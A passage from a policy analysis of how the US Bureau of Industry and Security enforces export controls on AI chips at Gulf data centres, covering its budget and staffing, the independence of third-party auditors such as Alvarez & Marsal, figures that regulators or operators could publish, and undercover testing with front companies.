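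BIS could not inspect many data centres itself. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for the 2026 fiscal year, with 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He described these resources as "spread too thin". The administration asked Congress for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials overseas in 2027, but Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which is far more than the request would provide.

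Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports a total BIS budget of $235 million for 2026 and a request for $450 million for 2027. In a few weeks of 2025, Super Micro's insiders allegedly helped send servers worth more than twice the 2026 budget to China. A Senate bill would provide BIS with $414.2 million for 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

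These officials check goods of every kind, not only AI chips. Mondaq reports that BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. Export control officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. If there were 25 officers that year, each did about 65 on average, or more than one a week. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS's checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong covered less than 1% of the items exported there each year.

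More money would help, but BIS also needs people with the right skills. GAO found in 2025 that BIS's funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 since 2013, but that it had no long-term workforce plan. An officer who can verify the destination of machine tools may not know how to read a data centre's job logs. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that even $450 million would not fully close the gap, and that the most practical methods rely on private companies working alongside BIS.

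### How independent are the auditors?

Alvarez & Marsal shows how hard it is to find an independent auditor. The Commerce Department approved the firm as security consultant for KAUST's GPU partition. Members of the same team helped design and build G42's Regulated Technology Environment while at another firm. In its July 2026 paper, Alvarez & Marsal proposes making third-party oversight a permanent part of the rules for the riskiest sites, which would create work for firms like itself. It discloses all this in a footnote and asks readers to take it into account. It leaves open how to accredit such firms and control their conflicts of interest.

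Alvarez & Marsal argues that the approach is "already working" because KAUST's machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026 and G42 has produced leading Arabic and medical language models. These results are good evidence that strict controls are compatible with fast computers and useful research, but they are not evidence that the controls keep restricted people out, because a machine with no screening would be just as fast. The firm itself describes checking what customers do with the chips as "only partially solved".

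Alvarez & Marsal also wants assurance firms to be "embedded from design through operations". A consultant who knows the system can spot problems early, but one who helped design a screening process has a reason not to find that it failed. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addressed a similar problem in accounting by barring auditors of listed companies from designing those clients' financial information systems.

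An operator that hires and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one. BIS could instead assign auditors to sites, pay them from a fee on operators and repeat some of their checks itself. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors, though Grunewald has co-written a proposal for one.

Strict independence would have drawbacks. Qualified people are already scarce, and some of the best learned by building the systems that now need auditing. If BIS disqualified everyone who built those systems, the remaining auditors might not know where to look. An auditor who worked for several operators would also hold customer lists and building plans that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

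### What BIS and operators could publish

Audits won't help the researcher in London if only BIS and the operator read the results. One compromise is the IAEA's practice of publishing yearly conclusions about states' compliance while keeping inspection details confidential. The US State Department also publishes yearly results from Blue Lantern, its programme of checks on arms exports. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, officials judged fewer than a third of the cases they closed in the 2025 fiscal year unfavourable. These results show that the checks find problems, but not how common problems are across all arms exports, because officials concentrate on risky cases.

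For a Gulf data centre, BIS or the operator could publish:

- the definition of a restricted person in each licence or agreement
- the number of customers, and how many the operator refused or removed
- how many customers an auditor investigated, how the auditor chose them and how many failed
- who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor had helped to design the controls
- the number of chips at the site, rounded to the nearest thousand.

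None of this would name a customer or reveal what triggers a closer look. The figures on audits would let outsiders repeat the calculation above and judge how much assurance a clean report gave. If a small operator had refused only one customer, rivals could guess who it was, so the operator might have to combine several years' figures.

The law already lets the Secretary of Commerce release such figures if the Secretary decides that doing so is in the national interest, and operators can publish their own. Another confidentiality clause in the U.S. Code expressly mentions publishing anonymised information and releasing details with the parties' consent, so Congress could copy it into ECRA. BIS could include the figures in the report on export controls that it must send to Congress by 31 December each year under the U.S. Code's *§ 4824. Annual report to Congress*.

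The hardest thing to measure is how often the checks detect a disguised customer, which the example above assumed to be half the time. BIS could measure this by posing as a restricted customer. ECRA lets it set up companies for undercover investigations where these are necessary to detect and prosecute violations. If BIS suspected that restricted companies were renting through fronts, it could create 20 fronts of its own, apply for accounts at several operators and count how many were accepted. It would probably need the host government's consent in the Emirates, and would have to keep the operators from finding out beforehand. Afterwards it could publish the share of fronts accepted without naming the operators.
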